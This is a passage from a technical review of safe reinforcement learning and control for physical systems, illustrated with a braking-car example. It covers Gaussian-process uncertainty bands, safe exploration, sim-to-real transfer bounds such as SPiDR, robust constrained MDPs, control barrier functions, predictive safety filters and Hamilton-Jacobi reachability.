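The band assumes that e is a fixed function of z. If rain starts after the 960 measurements and friction drops to 0.5, the true correction becomes −2.9, far outside the band. The theorem is still correct, but it no longer applies to this road unless wetness is one of the inputs.

### Planning with the band

Model predictive control is well suited to using such a band. At each time step, the controller searches for the sequence of actions that gives the best predicted result over a short horizon without breaking a constraint. It applies only the first action, then measures the new state and searches again. Robust versions plan for the worst disturbance the designer considers possible, which Drgoňa and colleagues say often makes them overcautious. A learned band can be narrower than this worst case wherever data are available.

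Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, predict a set of possible states instead of a single state. The set is an ellipsoid, and it advances one time step as follows:

1. Move the ellipsoid through the physics h, linearised at its centre, and shift it by the estimated correction m.
2. Work out how far the true next state could lie from this prediction. The allowance is βσ at the centre, plus a term for the curvature of h that the linearisation ignores and a term for how much e can vary across the ellipsoid.
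3. Enclose the result in a new, larger ellipsoid, and repeat until the end of the horizon.

The constraints must hold for the whole ellipsoid. For a limit of the form aᵀx ≤ b, with a now a vector, and an ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q, this means

aᵀp + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b.

The square root is the distance from the centre of the ellipsoid to its edge in the direction of the limit. The planned path must stay at least that far inside the limit, which engineers call constraint tightening. For the car after 60 measurements, the uncertainty band around its position is 0.2 m wide after half a second of full braking, 0.8 m after a full second, and 1.7 m by the time the car stops. The planned stopping point must therefore be about 1 m short of the wall.

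The sets can grow very quickly if the plan is a fixed list of actions, because the actions don't adjust to errors along the way. Koller and colleagues therefore plan with a feedback rule that steers the state back towards the centre of the set.

Tightened constraints alone are not enough, because the planner checks them only up to its horizon. If the horizon is half a second and the car is 6 m from the wall, the car can coast for 5 m with every predicted state satisfying the constraint, but it is then too close to the wall to stop. Koller and colleagues rule this out by requiring the last ellipsoid to lie inside a known safe set, from which a backup controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. For the car, the set could consist of all states at least v²/(2 × 6.05) metres from the wall, and the backup would be full braking.

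Safety then carries over from one step to the next. If the next search finds a valid plan, the controller uses it. If not, it finishes the previous plan, which ends in the safe set, and then hands over to the backup. The first action only has to leave such an escape route open, so the controller can take a different path to do its task.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the guarantee holds for all steps of the operating time together. The risk does not accumulate because the guarantee at every step depends on the same event, that the band contains e everywhere. Jagdt and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian process to each of n state variables, so the total risk in their version is at most nδ. The proof by Koller and colleagues assumes that the real system is deterministic, with noise only in the measurements. Gusts or bumps that push the state itself would need a separate allowance.

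Many practical controllers offer weaker guarantees. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), which covers batch processes, tightens each constraint by a multiple of the predicted standard deviation to limit the violation probability at each time step. It also allows soft constraints, which penalize violations in the objective, but notes that the chosen confidence is then no longer guaranteed.

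### Safe exploration since 2017

Narrowing the band requires measurements from the real system, and taking them can be dangerous. Safe exploration means choosing informative experiments that the current band shows to be safe. An influential early paper, *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017), uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, and must fall at every step. The energy of a mechanical system is often a good candidate. If the function falls at every state where its value is at most c, a system that starts among those states stays there and settles at the target.

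Since e is uncertain, so is the next value of the function. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore laid a grid over the states and required that, even in the worst case within the band, the function fall at each grid point by enough to ensure that it also falls between points. The algorithm computes the largest region that meets this condition, takes a measurement where the model is least certain, choosing only among actions that keep the system inside the region, and updates the policy. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the computed region always lies inside the true safe region and no experiment leaves it.

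The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. Their physical model was linear, used too low a mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the algorithm had enlarged the safe region and improved a neural-network policy considerably, and the pendulum never fell. But the experiment used β = 2 instead of the value in the theorem, which the researchers found too conservative for efficient learning. They acknowledged that with β = 2 the condition holds with high probability for each state separately, not for all states jointly. The grid also limits the method, because its number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

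Predictive control avoids the grid by checking only the states the machine may soon reach. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) introduced the ellipsoid method. The 2019 paper extended it to reinforcement learning and reported simulated tests on a pendulum and on a cart balancing a pole.

These controllers solve an optimisation problem at every time step. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, whose theorem on expected cost appeared earlier, instead trains a policy between runs. The physics in its Gaussian process can come from a simulator, and B then limits the sim-to-real gap. The algorithm draws many possible dynamics models and accepts a policy only if it meets a tightened cost limit in all of them. With enough draws, at least one is probably close to the real system.

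The number of draws required by the paper's formula grows exponentially with B². With two state variables and δ = 0.05, it is at least 24,000 when B = 3 and more than 10¹⁶ when B = 6. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that far fewer were sufficient in practice. In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the method stayed within the cost limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both tasks. The theorem also requires a starting policy that is safe for every correction within the initial limit. Such a policy may not exist if the simulator is poor, because B must then be large.

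Computing time is another obstacle. Fitting an ordinary Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. Jagdt and colleagues approximate the kernel with a fixed set of sine and cosine waves, so computing time depends mainly on the number of waves. Their method has a uniform error bound, with extra terms for the waves left out. As far as the researchers know, earlier fast approximations had no such bound. On a simulated pendulum, the method explored about as well as the full Gaussian process, and its computing time hardly changed as the data set grew.

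Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace Gaussian processes with an algorithm that estimates how safe a state is from a weighted average of nearby measurements, which it can update in constant time. In tests on artificial grids and Martian terrain data, it found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, in a fraction of the time and without a safety violation. But this problem is easier than controlling a machine with uncertain dynamics, because the states form a finite grid and the result of each action is known exactly. Only the safety and reward of each state are unknown.

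Other work reduces β itself. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares several bounds in a control problem where the basic dynamics are known but an added term is unknown. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound gave the lowest success rate, while two tighter bounds gave substantially higher rates even with little data.

### The dispute over the complexity limit

All the Gaussian-process guarantees above need a value for B. Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can supply one in practice. They studied SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm that tunes settings such as controller gains by trying them on the real system. It must avoid any setting whose performance falls below a threshold. Published implementations had replaced the proven β with a round number such as 2, 3 or 4. They accept that this has often worked, but the replacement voids the guarantee, and SafeOpt is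 meant for cases where even one failure is unacceptable.

They ran the algorithm 10,000 times on a randomly generated function. With β = 2, it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. With the proven formula for β, δ = 0.01 and B set to the true norm, it never did. But the formula's guarantee depends on B being right. When they set B to 2.5, well below the true norm, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although δ = 0.01 should allow only about 100.

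Choosing a very large B can make the controller too cautious. In the braking example, raising B from 3 to 10 increases the allowed stopping distance after 60 measurements from 8.3 m to 9.7 m. In SafeOpt, an excessive value can prevent the algorithm from trying anything new. It is also unclear what counts as large, because the norm has no direct physical meaning. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that typical engineering knowledge currently cannot provide an upper bound on the norm.

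Data do not give an upper bound on the norm of e either. The simplest function that fits the measurements has a norm no larger than that of e, and the norm of e could be larger because e could dip sharply between two measured points. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) describes finding a reliable bound that is not overly cautious as an open problem. One workaround it lists is to multiply the norm of the fitted function by a safety factor. Choosing the factor is again a matter of judgement, and if it is too small, the guarantee fails with no sign of this in the data.

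Fiedler and colleagues propose replacing B with a Lipschitz constant L, the greatest rate at which the function can change, and a limit E on the measurement noise. If a measurement at z′ gives y, the function at z is at least y − E − L‖z − z′‖. Suppose a braking test at 10 m/s measures a deceleration of 6.85 m/s², the noise is at most 0.5 m/s², and the deceleration changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each m/s of speed. At 20 m/s, the deceleration is then at least 6.85 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 5.35 m/s². If L and E are correct, this bound is certain and needs no δ. The method still uses the Gaussian process to choose which experiments to run, but an error in β can no longer make them unsafe.

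An engineer can relate the maximum slope L to known properties of a brake or a motor, which is an advantage over the norm. However, each bound relies on a single measurement, so repeated tests do not average out the noise as they do in a Gaussian process. Murali and colleagues do average measurements, but their error bound never falls below L times the radius over which they average. L must also be assumed. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that L, like the norm, is unknown and that it is about as difficult to estimate. Fiedler and colleagues themselves warn against estimating L during operation, since the experiments would have to be safe before L was known.

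Other researchers keep the norm and try to estimate it safely. *PACSBO* (2024) presents a SafeOpt-type algorithm that does not need B in advance, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* proves a safety theorem for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm from data. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) develops an estimate for functions that a designer can sample safely and without noise. The estimate suits a function that a computer can evaluate, such as a slow controller that a faster one is meant to imitate. Jagdt and colleagues could likewise set B from noise-free samples of the model error, because their "real" pendulum was a simulation. Such samples are not available for a physical machine, because every measurement of the correction is noisy and collecting one in an untested state carries the risk that the bound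 is meant to control.

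## What can be proved when the simulator is wrong

Error bounds like those from a Gaussian process apply to single predictions, but a policy trained in a simulator makes thousands of decisions, and small prediction errors can add up over a run. The theory of sim-to-real transfer bounds how much worse the policy can perform over a whole run on the real system than in simulation. Every such bound depends on an assumption about how much the real system differs from the simulator.

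### Training on many simulators

For domain randomisation, the designer collects the unknown physical parameters, such as friction, mass and motor strength, in a list ξ and chooses a probability distribution for it. Each draw of ξ gives one simulator. Training runs the policy in many of these simulators in parallel and solves

maximise E[J_ξ(π)] subject to E[C_ξ(π)] ≤ d,

where J_ξ and C_ξ are the expected total reward and cost in simulator ξ, and E averages over the draws. As and colleagues call the method the de facto tool for sim-to-real transfer because it is simple and scales well.

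A policy can have a low average crash probability across the simulated roads and still crash on the real one. Tightening the limit on that average only makes such roads rarer, because braking later earns more reward and training therefore pushes the crash probability up to the limit. For example, if friction coefficients are drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 0.8 and the crash probability is limited to 0.1, the trained policy brakes 9.6 m from the wall and crashes on the slipperiest tenth of the simulated roads. If the real road has a coefficient of 0.52, the policy's crash probability there is 1.

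A policy with memory could adapt, because the first moments of braking give some information about the friction. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses domain randomisation as a decision problem in which the simulator's identity is hidden from the policy. Its theory covers lost reward but not safety constraints.

Training a policy on a wider range of simulator parameters does not always make it safe. As and colleagues widened the throttle range for a simulated race car from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The policy still broke its cost limit in a test simulator with tyre forces, which none of the training simulators included.

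### A bound on the real cost

As and colleagues prove that

C_real(π) ≤ E[C_ξ(π)] + γL/(1 − γ) · E[D(s, a)].

The left side is the expected total cost on the real system, and the first term on the right is the simulated cost that domain randomisation already limits. The other symbols mean the following:

- D(s, a) is the one-step prediction error after action a in state s. Formally it is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the simulator's distribution of next states to match the real one. If neither system is random, it is just the distance between the predicted and the actual next state. For a car braking fully with a true friction coefficient of 0.5, a simulator that uses 0.8 is wrong by about 0.03 m/s after a step of 10 milliseconds.
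- The average of D runs over the simulators and over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. Later steps count for less because of discounting.
- L is a Lipschitz constant, the most by which the expected future cost on the real system can change per unit change in the state.
- γ is the discount factor.

The proof compares runs that start in the simulator and switch to the real system after k steps:

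1. With k = 0, the whole run is real and costs C_real. As k grows, the cost approaches the simulated cost.
2. Raising k by one replaces a single real step with a simulated one. This shifts the next state by D on average, so the cost of everything that follows changes by at most LD. Discounting multiplies the change by γᵏ⁺¹.
3. If the average error is the same at every step, the changes add up to at most LD(γ + γ² + γ³ + …), which equals γLD/(1 − γ).

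The factor 1/(1 − γ) is therefore the effective number of steps, which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Each step adds a new error, and the bound covers the case in which none of these errors cancel.

With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the multiplier is 99. Suppose the simulated cost is 5 and the budget is 10. An average error of 0.02 gives a bound of 5 + 1.98 = 6.98, so the policy stays within the budget. An error of 0.06 gives 5 + 5.94 = 10.94. The real cost could still be below 10, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The guarantee holds only for average errors up to about 0.05. With γ = 0.999, the multiplier is 999 and that limit falls to about 0.005.

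The bound applies equally to simulators built from equations and those learned from data. Physical knowledge helps only by making D smaller, especially in states with no recorded data.

L is much harder to determine than γ. For a braking car with no randomness, the future cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the point where the remaining distance becomes too short, so no finite L exists. Random variation in grip smooths the jump. If it spreads the jump over half a metre, L is at least 2 per metre, and a position error of only 5 mm per step adds 99 × 2 × 0.005 = 0.99 to the bound. The bound is then useless for a crash probability, which cannot exceed 1. It is more informative for costs that build up gradually, such as time spent too close to an obstacle.

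A related bound does not use L. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) measures the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. If runs start from the same states and a step costs at most c_max, an average distance of ε adds at most γc_max ε/(1 − γ)² to the cost. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because an error can occur at any step, and the other because each error may lead to the maximum cost at every later step. With γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, an average distance of 0.001 adds at most 9.9. The bound is useless for deterministic systems, because two exact predictions that differ even slightly are at the maximum distance of 1.

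### The SPiDR algorithm

SPiDR, the algorithm that As and colleagues derive from their bound, is short for Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization. It moves the allowance for prediction errors into the cost itself. In theory, each simulated step costs

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + γL/(1 − γ) · max D(s, a),

where the maximum is over all simulators. Their theorem covers any policy that keeps the expected total of c̃ within the budget d in simulation. The penalised cost is never lower than the right side of the bound, so the real cost is at most d as well. The theorem presupposes that such a policy exists.

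This penalty is larger than the proof requires. It already includes the factor 1/(1 − γ), and summing it over a run introduces that factor again, so a penalty of γL times the error at each step would be enough. In the numerical example, an error of 0.02 requires a penalty of 0.0198 per step, or 1.98 in total. The published formula adds 1.98 per step, or 198 in total, so no policy could stay within a budget of 10.

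Neither version is computable without data from the real system, because D compares the simulator with reality. SPiDR replaces the penalty with a measure of how much the randomised simulators disagree:

1. Draw a batch of simulators, and for each of them a further group of n simulators.
2. Run the policy in each simulator of the batch. At every step, let the n others predict the next state from the same state and action.
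3. Compute the variance of each component of these predictions, and add the variances to get v(s, a).
4. Record the cost of the step as c(s, a) + λv(s, a), where λ is a constant, and continue from the next state in the original simulator.
5. Pass the recorded runs to any algorithm that solves a CMDP.

In their simulated tests, groups of eight or more kept the cost within budget, and groups of up to 32 barely lengthened training.

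In the braking car example, the penalty makes training favour braking early and gently. Under full braking, simulators with friction coefficients between 0.5 and 0.8 predict different decelerations. At a gentle 4 m/s², the tyres grip on every simulated road, so their predictions match and the penalty is zero. The car then stops in 12.5 m on every road in the range.

The designer could also train with a smaller budget. In the numerical example, lowering it from 10 to 4.06 would allow for an average error of 0.06. But this imposes the same caution in every state, even where the simulator is accurate, and algorithms for CMDPs struggle when the budget is close to zero. When As and colleagues tried it on a real race car, even a training budget of zero did not keep the car within its limit. SPiDR can be overcautious too, because simulators may differ in ways that don't affect safety.

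### From the theorem to the code

The theorem requires a penalty at least as large as the one derived from the true error, but the code uses λv. Disagreement among simulators measures how far they are from one another, not from reality, so it is zero if they all share the same error.

As and colleagues connect the two quantities with a further theorem. It assumes that the real dynamics lie within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from the mixture of all the simulators, and that each simulator does too. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is infinite if the real system can reach a next state that the mixture rules out, so the simulators must between them allow for everything the real system can do. For a given state and action, with a chosen level of confidence,

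max D ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n,

where C₁ to C₄ do not depend on n except through logarithms. The last two terms shrink as n grows, but C₂ε remains. In the proof, C₂ is at least 4/3 of the diameter of the state space, the greatest distance between any two states. With a diameter of 10 and ε = 0.01, the leftover error is at least 0.13, well above the 0.05 that the numerical example can tolerate.

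The variance v is a squared quantity, so its units also differ from those of the true error. Halving the disagreement divides v by four but may only halve the error. To deal with this, the proof assumes that the predictions always have some minimum spread. A large enough λ then covers the leftover error as well, but the required size depends on ε, which nobody has measured.

In practice, As and colleagues choose λ by trial. They record the typical size of v in simulation, pick a range of λ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, and start on the real system with the largest value. They then lower λ until the real cost is close to the budget. They argue that the first deployment is already safe if the initial λ is large enough, so real runs are needed only to improve performance. Whether it is large enough depends on the simulator's accuracy, which must be judged, much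 like the complexity limit B for a Gaussian process. Tangri and Calliess object that the guarantee applies to the training procedure and the assumed range of dynamics, and does not certify an individual policy on a particular machine.

There is some evidence that the substitute works. On all six simulated tasks, the average penalty exceeded the measured gap in cost between the training and test simulators, although only barely for a walking humanoid. SPiDR also kept a race car and a four-legged robot within their cost limits. These results support the choice of λ for those systems, but they don't provide a value for other machines.

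### Optimising against the worst case

In a robust CMDP, the designer specifies a set of possible dynamics, called the uncertainty set, and the policy must meet the budget under every member of the set rather than on average over simulators. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also maximises the worst-case reward over this set. If the set contains the real dynamics, the policy meets its budget on the real system, and the designer doesn't need L, λ or a probability for each road. With friction coefficients from 0.5 to 0.8, a car that brakes fully must now start 10.2 m from the wall, because the budget of 0.1 applies to each road separately.

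Finding such a policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets even without a safety constraint, as *ADARL* (2025) notes, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Most methods therefore assume rectangularity, which Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, describe as letting an opponent choose the worst dynamics independently for every state and action. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) notes that dynamic programming is efficient for rectangular uncertainty sets.

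Rectangularity makes the policy excessively cautious. Suppose a pendulum must stay within 30° of vertical and its motor strength is uncertain by 20%. Under rectangularity, the motor can be 20% too strong whenever it pushes the pendulum towards the limit and 20% too weak whenever it pulls it back. The policy must be safe even in this case, although no real motor behaves that way.

An uncertainty set that ignores physics can be even worse. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* works out its algorithm in detail for a contamination set, in which the next state follows the nominal model with probability 1 − δ and can otherwise be any state. With δ = 0.001, a run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one arbitrary jump, and the worst jump puts the car into the wall, so no policy could have a worst-case crash probability below 63%. A range of friction coefficients is more realistic because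 it excludes such jumps. But if the coefficient is unknown and constant throughout a run, the set is not rectangular, and the efficient methods do not solve the problem exactly.

Constraints add another difficulty, because the dynamics that are worst for the cost may not be worst for the reward. The usual approach combines the two into a weighted sum and improves the policy by following the sum's gradient. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) proves that this approach can get stuck at a poor policy when the gradients of the objective and the constraint conflict. The paper's algorithm follows only one of the two gradients at a time, inside a bisection search. It was the first algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for a robust CMDP. To come within ε of the optimum, it needs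 on the order of 1/ε⁴ evaluations of worst-case performance, so ten times the precision takes about 10,000 times as many evaluations.

Each evaluation also takes more work than an ordinary simulated run. An early algorithm, from *Robust Constrained-MDPs* by Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), searches for the worst transition probabilities in the set. Because of this complexity, As and colleagues use a penalty, which leaves existing training code almost unchanged.

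### A safety margin around the training dynamics

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, address the case where the designer does not know the uncertainty set during training. They train a policy, the guide, to move around safely in a source environment, such as a simulator, without a task. In the target environment, a second policy learns the task, and the guide takes over for the rest of the run as soon as any cost occurs.

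Their theorem makes three main assumptions. The possible target dynamics must lie within a bounded distance of one another, the target's cost budget must be no tighter than the source's, and target states must translate into source states without losing information relevant to safety. There is then a radius δ such that any policy safe under all dynamics within δ of the source is also safe under all the target dynamics. The proof takes δ to be the distance from the source to the farthest target. For example, if the source road has a friction coefficient of 0.8 and the target's may be as low as 0.5, δ is 0.3 and the guide must be safe for every coefficient from 0.5 to 1.1.

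A large enough margin always works, but the theorem can't be used to find δ without knowing the target, and a policy with that much margin may not exist. Training doesn't control δ directly either. Zubia and colleagues create the margin by disturbing the guide's actions during training, for example by mixing in random noise, and they acknowledge that a link between the amount of noise and δ is proven only in specific cases.

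They therefore tested the guides in simulation on 64 combinations of mass and friction, each between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original value. In the simplest environment, where the cost budget was 5, the worst expected cost was 805 for a guide trained without noise and 3.2 for one trained with a noise weight of 0.29. In the most crowded environment, where the budget was 25, the worst expected cost was 537 without noise and 859 with the same noise weight. Zubia and colleagues warn that these figures come from a single batch of guides and cannot rank the noise levels. The figures do show that adding noise does not ensure the margin the theorem needs.

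### From a simplified model to the full one

Sometimes the designer knows the full equations but trains on a simpler model to save computing time. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) studies a drone whose policy chooses a thrust and a tilt angle. The simplified model assumes that the drone reaches the chosen angle instantly. In the full model, a conventional controller (the inner loop) turns the drone towards that angle with some lag.

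If the risk of any violation during a run is at most δ on the simplified model, they prove that the full model stays safe for the whole run with probability at least

1 − δ − M(e₀ + βR)/(1 − α).

Here e₀ is the initial error in the angle, α is the share of the error that remains after one step, and β is the error added per unit change in the commanded angle. R is the limit on the total expected change in the command over the run, and M measures how strongly an angle error affects the probabilities of the next position and speed.

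At each step, the total variation distance between the two models is at most M times the tracking error. The probability of any event, such as a run without violations, differs between the models by at most the sum of these distances over the run. The inner loop shrinks each error to α times its size at every step, so an error adds at most 1/(1 − α) times its initial size to the summed tracking error.

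With δ = 0.025, M = 0.5 per radian, β = 0.5, R = 0.1 radians and no initial error, the guaranteed probability is 92.5% for a quick inner loop (α = 0.5) and 72.5% for a slow one (α = 0.9). If R, the total change in the command, is 1 radian, even the quick loop guarantees only 47.5%. Rabiei and colleagues suggest training with a smaller δ to make up for the loss, but this cannot work if the loss alone exceeds the risk the designer can accept.

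The experiment used a simulated drone that had to fly to a point on the edge of its permitted area, with 100 starting conditions for each setting of the inner loop. Violations occurred only when the inner loop was both slow and poorly damped. This agrees with the direction of the theorem but does not test its bound. The published equations of motion contain no noise, so any error in the angle produces the maximum total variation distance and no finite M exists. Training also limited the average discounted cost per step to 0.025, whereas the theorem requires the expected number of unsafe steps in the whole run to be below 0.025.

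The theorem assumes the full model is exact. Position and speed must respond to the actual angle as the simplified model predicts, and runs must start from the same distribution of positions and speeds. The guarantee therefore covers the lag that the simplified model ignores, but not a wrong mass or a gust of wind that is missing from both models.

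## Safety functions computed from physical equations, and run-time filters

Sim-to-real bounds depend on how a trained policy behaves over a whole run, which is hard to predict for a neural network. Another approach is to use the equations of motion to calculate which states are still safe, then check every action against the result. Safety then doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, though it still requires the equations to be accurate.

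### Control barrier functions

For the car approaching a wall, let d be the distance, v the speed and a the greatest deceleration that the brakes and tyres can produce. The function

h = d − v²/(2a)

is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, so it is non-negative exactly when the car can still stop in time. On the dry road, where a = 7.85 m/s², a car 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s has h = 1.6 m.

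In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system stays in the set where h ≥ 0 if and only if h never decreases on the set's boundary. His theorem doesn't determine what a controller should do inside the set. Forbidding any decrease there would be safe but useless, because the car would have to brake fully at any distance from the wall. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a less restrictive condition, for systems in which the action enters the equations linearly. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state x, some available action u satisfies

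ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. With the simplest choice, α(h) = kh, h can shrink by at most a fraction k of its value per second. It therefore stays above h(0)e^(−kt), which never reaches zero.

If h also has a non-zero slope on the boundary, any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the system in the set. Ames and colleagues also give a converse for bounded sets. If some controller can keep the system inside, then h satisfies the condition for some α, so the condition is no stricter than necessary.

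For the car, let u be the deceleration. The distance falls at the rate v and the speed at the rate u, so ḣ = −v(1 − u/a), and the condition becomes

u ≥ a(1 − kh/v).

A safety filter chooses the action closest to the policy's proposal that meets this condition. It does this by minimising the squared difference between the two actions, a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every time step. For the car, the answer is the larger of the proposed braking and the right-hand side of the condition. With k = 1 per second, a car travelling at 10 m/s and 11.4 m from the wall must brake at 3.9 m/s² or more, so the filter raises a proposed 2 m/s² to 3.9 m/s² and leaves a proposed 5 m/s² unchanged.

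The constant k determines how late the filter acts. With k = 5 and the car moving at 10 m/s, the filter starts braking 8.4 m from the wall. On a wet road the car needs 10.2 m to stop, so if the filter still uses the dry value of a, the car hits the wall at more than 4 m/s. With k = 1, the same filter starts braking at 16.4 m and never commands more than 4.6 m/s², which is just within what the wet road allows, so the car stops safely. The theorem does not guarantee a safe stop in either case, because its assumption about a is false on the wet road.

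Ames and colleagues point out that if the condition also holds outside the safe set, the controller brings back a system that noise or model error has pushed out. This does not work for the car, because once h is negative, the condition requires more braking than the maximum, a. Even full braking only keeps h constant until the crash.

A filter can also stop a machine from finishing its task. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a filter can create new resting points, some of them stable, even if the original controller would always reach its target. A robot heading for a target directly behind a pillar may stop in front of it and stay there, because every small correction leads back to the same spot.

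### Filters that keep a backup plan

A suitable h is easy to find for a car but hard to find for most machines. Even for the car, the distance d doesn't work as h. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the braking action, so at high speed no action satisfies the condition. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes this problem more generally, explaining that a function based only on an obstacle's shape may leave no action that prevents a later collision.

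Predictive safety filters use a plan instead of a formula. The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) uses tightened constraints, a known safe set and a stored backup plan, like Koller and colleagues' planner, but leaves the task to the policy. At every step, it searches for a valid plan whose first action is as close as possible to the policy's proposal. If it finds none, it applies the next action of the stored plan.

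For the car, the known safe set can be as small as "standing still in front of the wall". Suppose the filter runs ten times a second. At 10 m/s, the car covers 1 m in one more step without braking, so the filter allows that step if the wall is at least 7.4 m away.

*Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) explains why a small set is enough. All the states from which a backup controller reaches the small set within T seconds without breaking a constraint form a larger set. This larger set contains the small one, and the system can always stay inside it. With full braking as the backup, it covers speeds up to 7.85 m/s for T = 1 second and 15.7 m/s for T = 2 seconds. This takes more computing time, because the filter must solve a generally nonlinear, non-convex optimisation problem at every step.

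*Backup-Based Safety Filters* compares three designs of this kind and identifies a limitation in their safety checks, which often test whether the backup manoeuvre would work, although the policy might have stayed safe without it. If the backup is straight-line braking, the filter overrides a policy that is about to steer around an obstacle as soon as the car can no longer stop in time.

A small model error can also leave the filter with no valid plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, therefore add a second planning problem that penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. They prove that its solutions steer the system back towards states where the original filter works, and demonstrate this in numerical examples. The system may violate the constraints during the recovery.

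### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe set directly from the equations of motion ẋ = f(x, u). As before, let the constraint be g(x) ≤ 0. The safety value function V(t, x) is the worst value that g reaches between time t and a final time T if the controller does everything it can to keep g low:

V(t, x) = min over actions of [max over times s from t to T of g(x(s))].

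The system can stay safe until T exactly when V ≤ 0.

There are two possibilities at any moment. Either the worst value of g occurs now, so V = g, or it is still to come, and V stays constant along the best path. One equation covers both cases:

min{ −∂V/∂t − min over u of ∇V·f(x, u), V − g(x) } = 0, with V(T, x) = g(x).

For the car, g = −d, and if T leaves enough time to stop, the solution is V = v²/(2a) − d, which is −h. Under a deceleration u, V changes at the rate v(1 − u/a). The lowest rate the brakes can achieve is zero, at u = a, as the equation requires. Solving the equation therefore gives both the barrier function and the safest action, so neither has to be guessed.

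The standard numerical method solves the equation backwards from T on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the car, which has two state variables, and would have 10²⁴ for a drone with 12. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) puts the practical limit at four or five state variables unless the system has a special structure.

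### Training a network on the equation

A neural network can represent V without a grid. In *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control*, Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025) train one on the residual of a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, much as a physics-informed neural network learns the motion of a pendulum. To account for performance as well as safety, they require the controller to minimise a running cost l(x), such as the distance to a target, plus a final cost φ(x), while keeping g(x) ≤ 0 at all times.

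The constraint makes this problem awkward, because the lowest achievable cost is infinite wherever safety is impossible. Tayal and colleagues avoid infinite values by adding a cost allowance z to the state. As the system moves, it spends the allowance at the rate l(x). They then define

V̂(t, x, z) = min over actions of max{ total cost − z, worst value of g }.

If V̂ ≤ 0, some sequence of actions keeps the system safe at a cost of at most z. V̂ satisfies the equation above with z as an extra state variable and final value max{φ(x) − z, g(x)}. During operation, a binary search finds the smallest z for which V̂ ≤ 0, which is the lowest cost of staying safe. The policy then takes the action that minimises ∇V̂·f.

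Training needs no recorded runs. The algorithm draws random times, states and allowances, computes the equation residual at those points and the error in the final values, and adjusts the network to reduce both. It starts with times close to T, where the answer is known, and gradually works backwards. The residual contains f, so the method requires a model of the dynamics, which Tayal and colleagues assume is known.

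In their simplest test, a simulated boat must reach an island in a current without hitting two boulders. Including the allowance, the problem has three state variables, few enough for a grid solution. The network identified the same unsafe region as the grid and took 122 minutes to train. Tayal and colleagues cite a figure from earlier work of about 390 minutes for a grid of 210 × 210 × 210 points. The other two tests have too many state variables for a grid. The test with a vehicle chasing a moving target among obstacles has 8, and the one with five agents crossing paths has 20.

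Tayal and colleagues also compared their policy with a conventional planner followed by a barrier-function filter. Neither broke a constraint in any of the three tasks, but the filtered planner's average cost was 51%, 42% and 192% higher. A filter checks only the next action and has no information about the task, so it may steer the system to a safe state that makes the task harder. All the tests used the same equations as the training, so they measure errors in the network but not errors in the equations.

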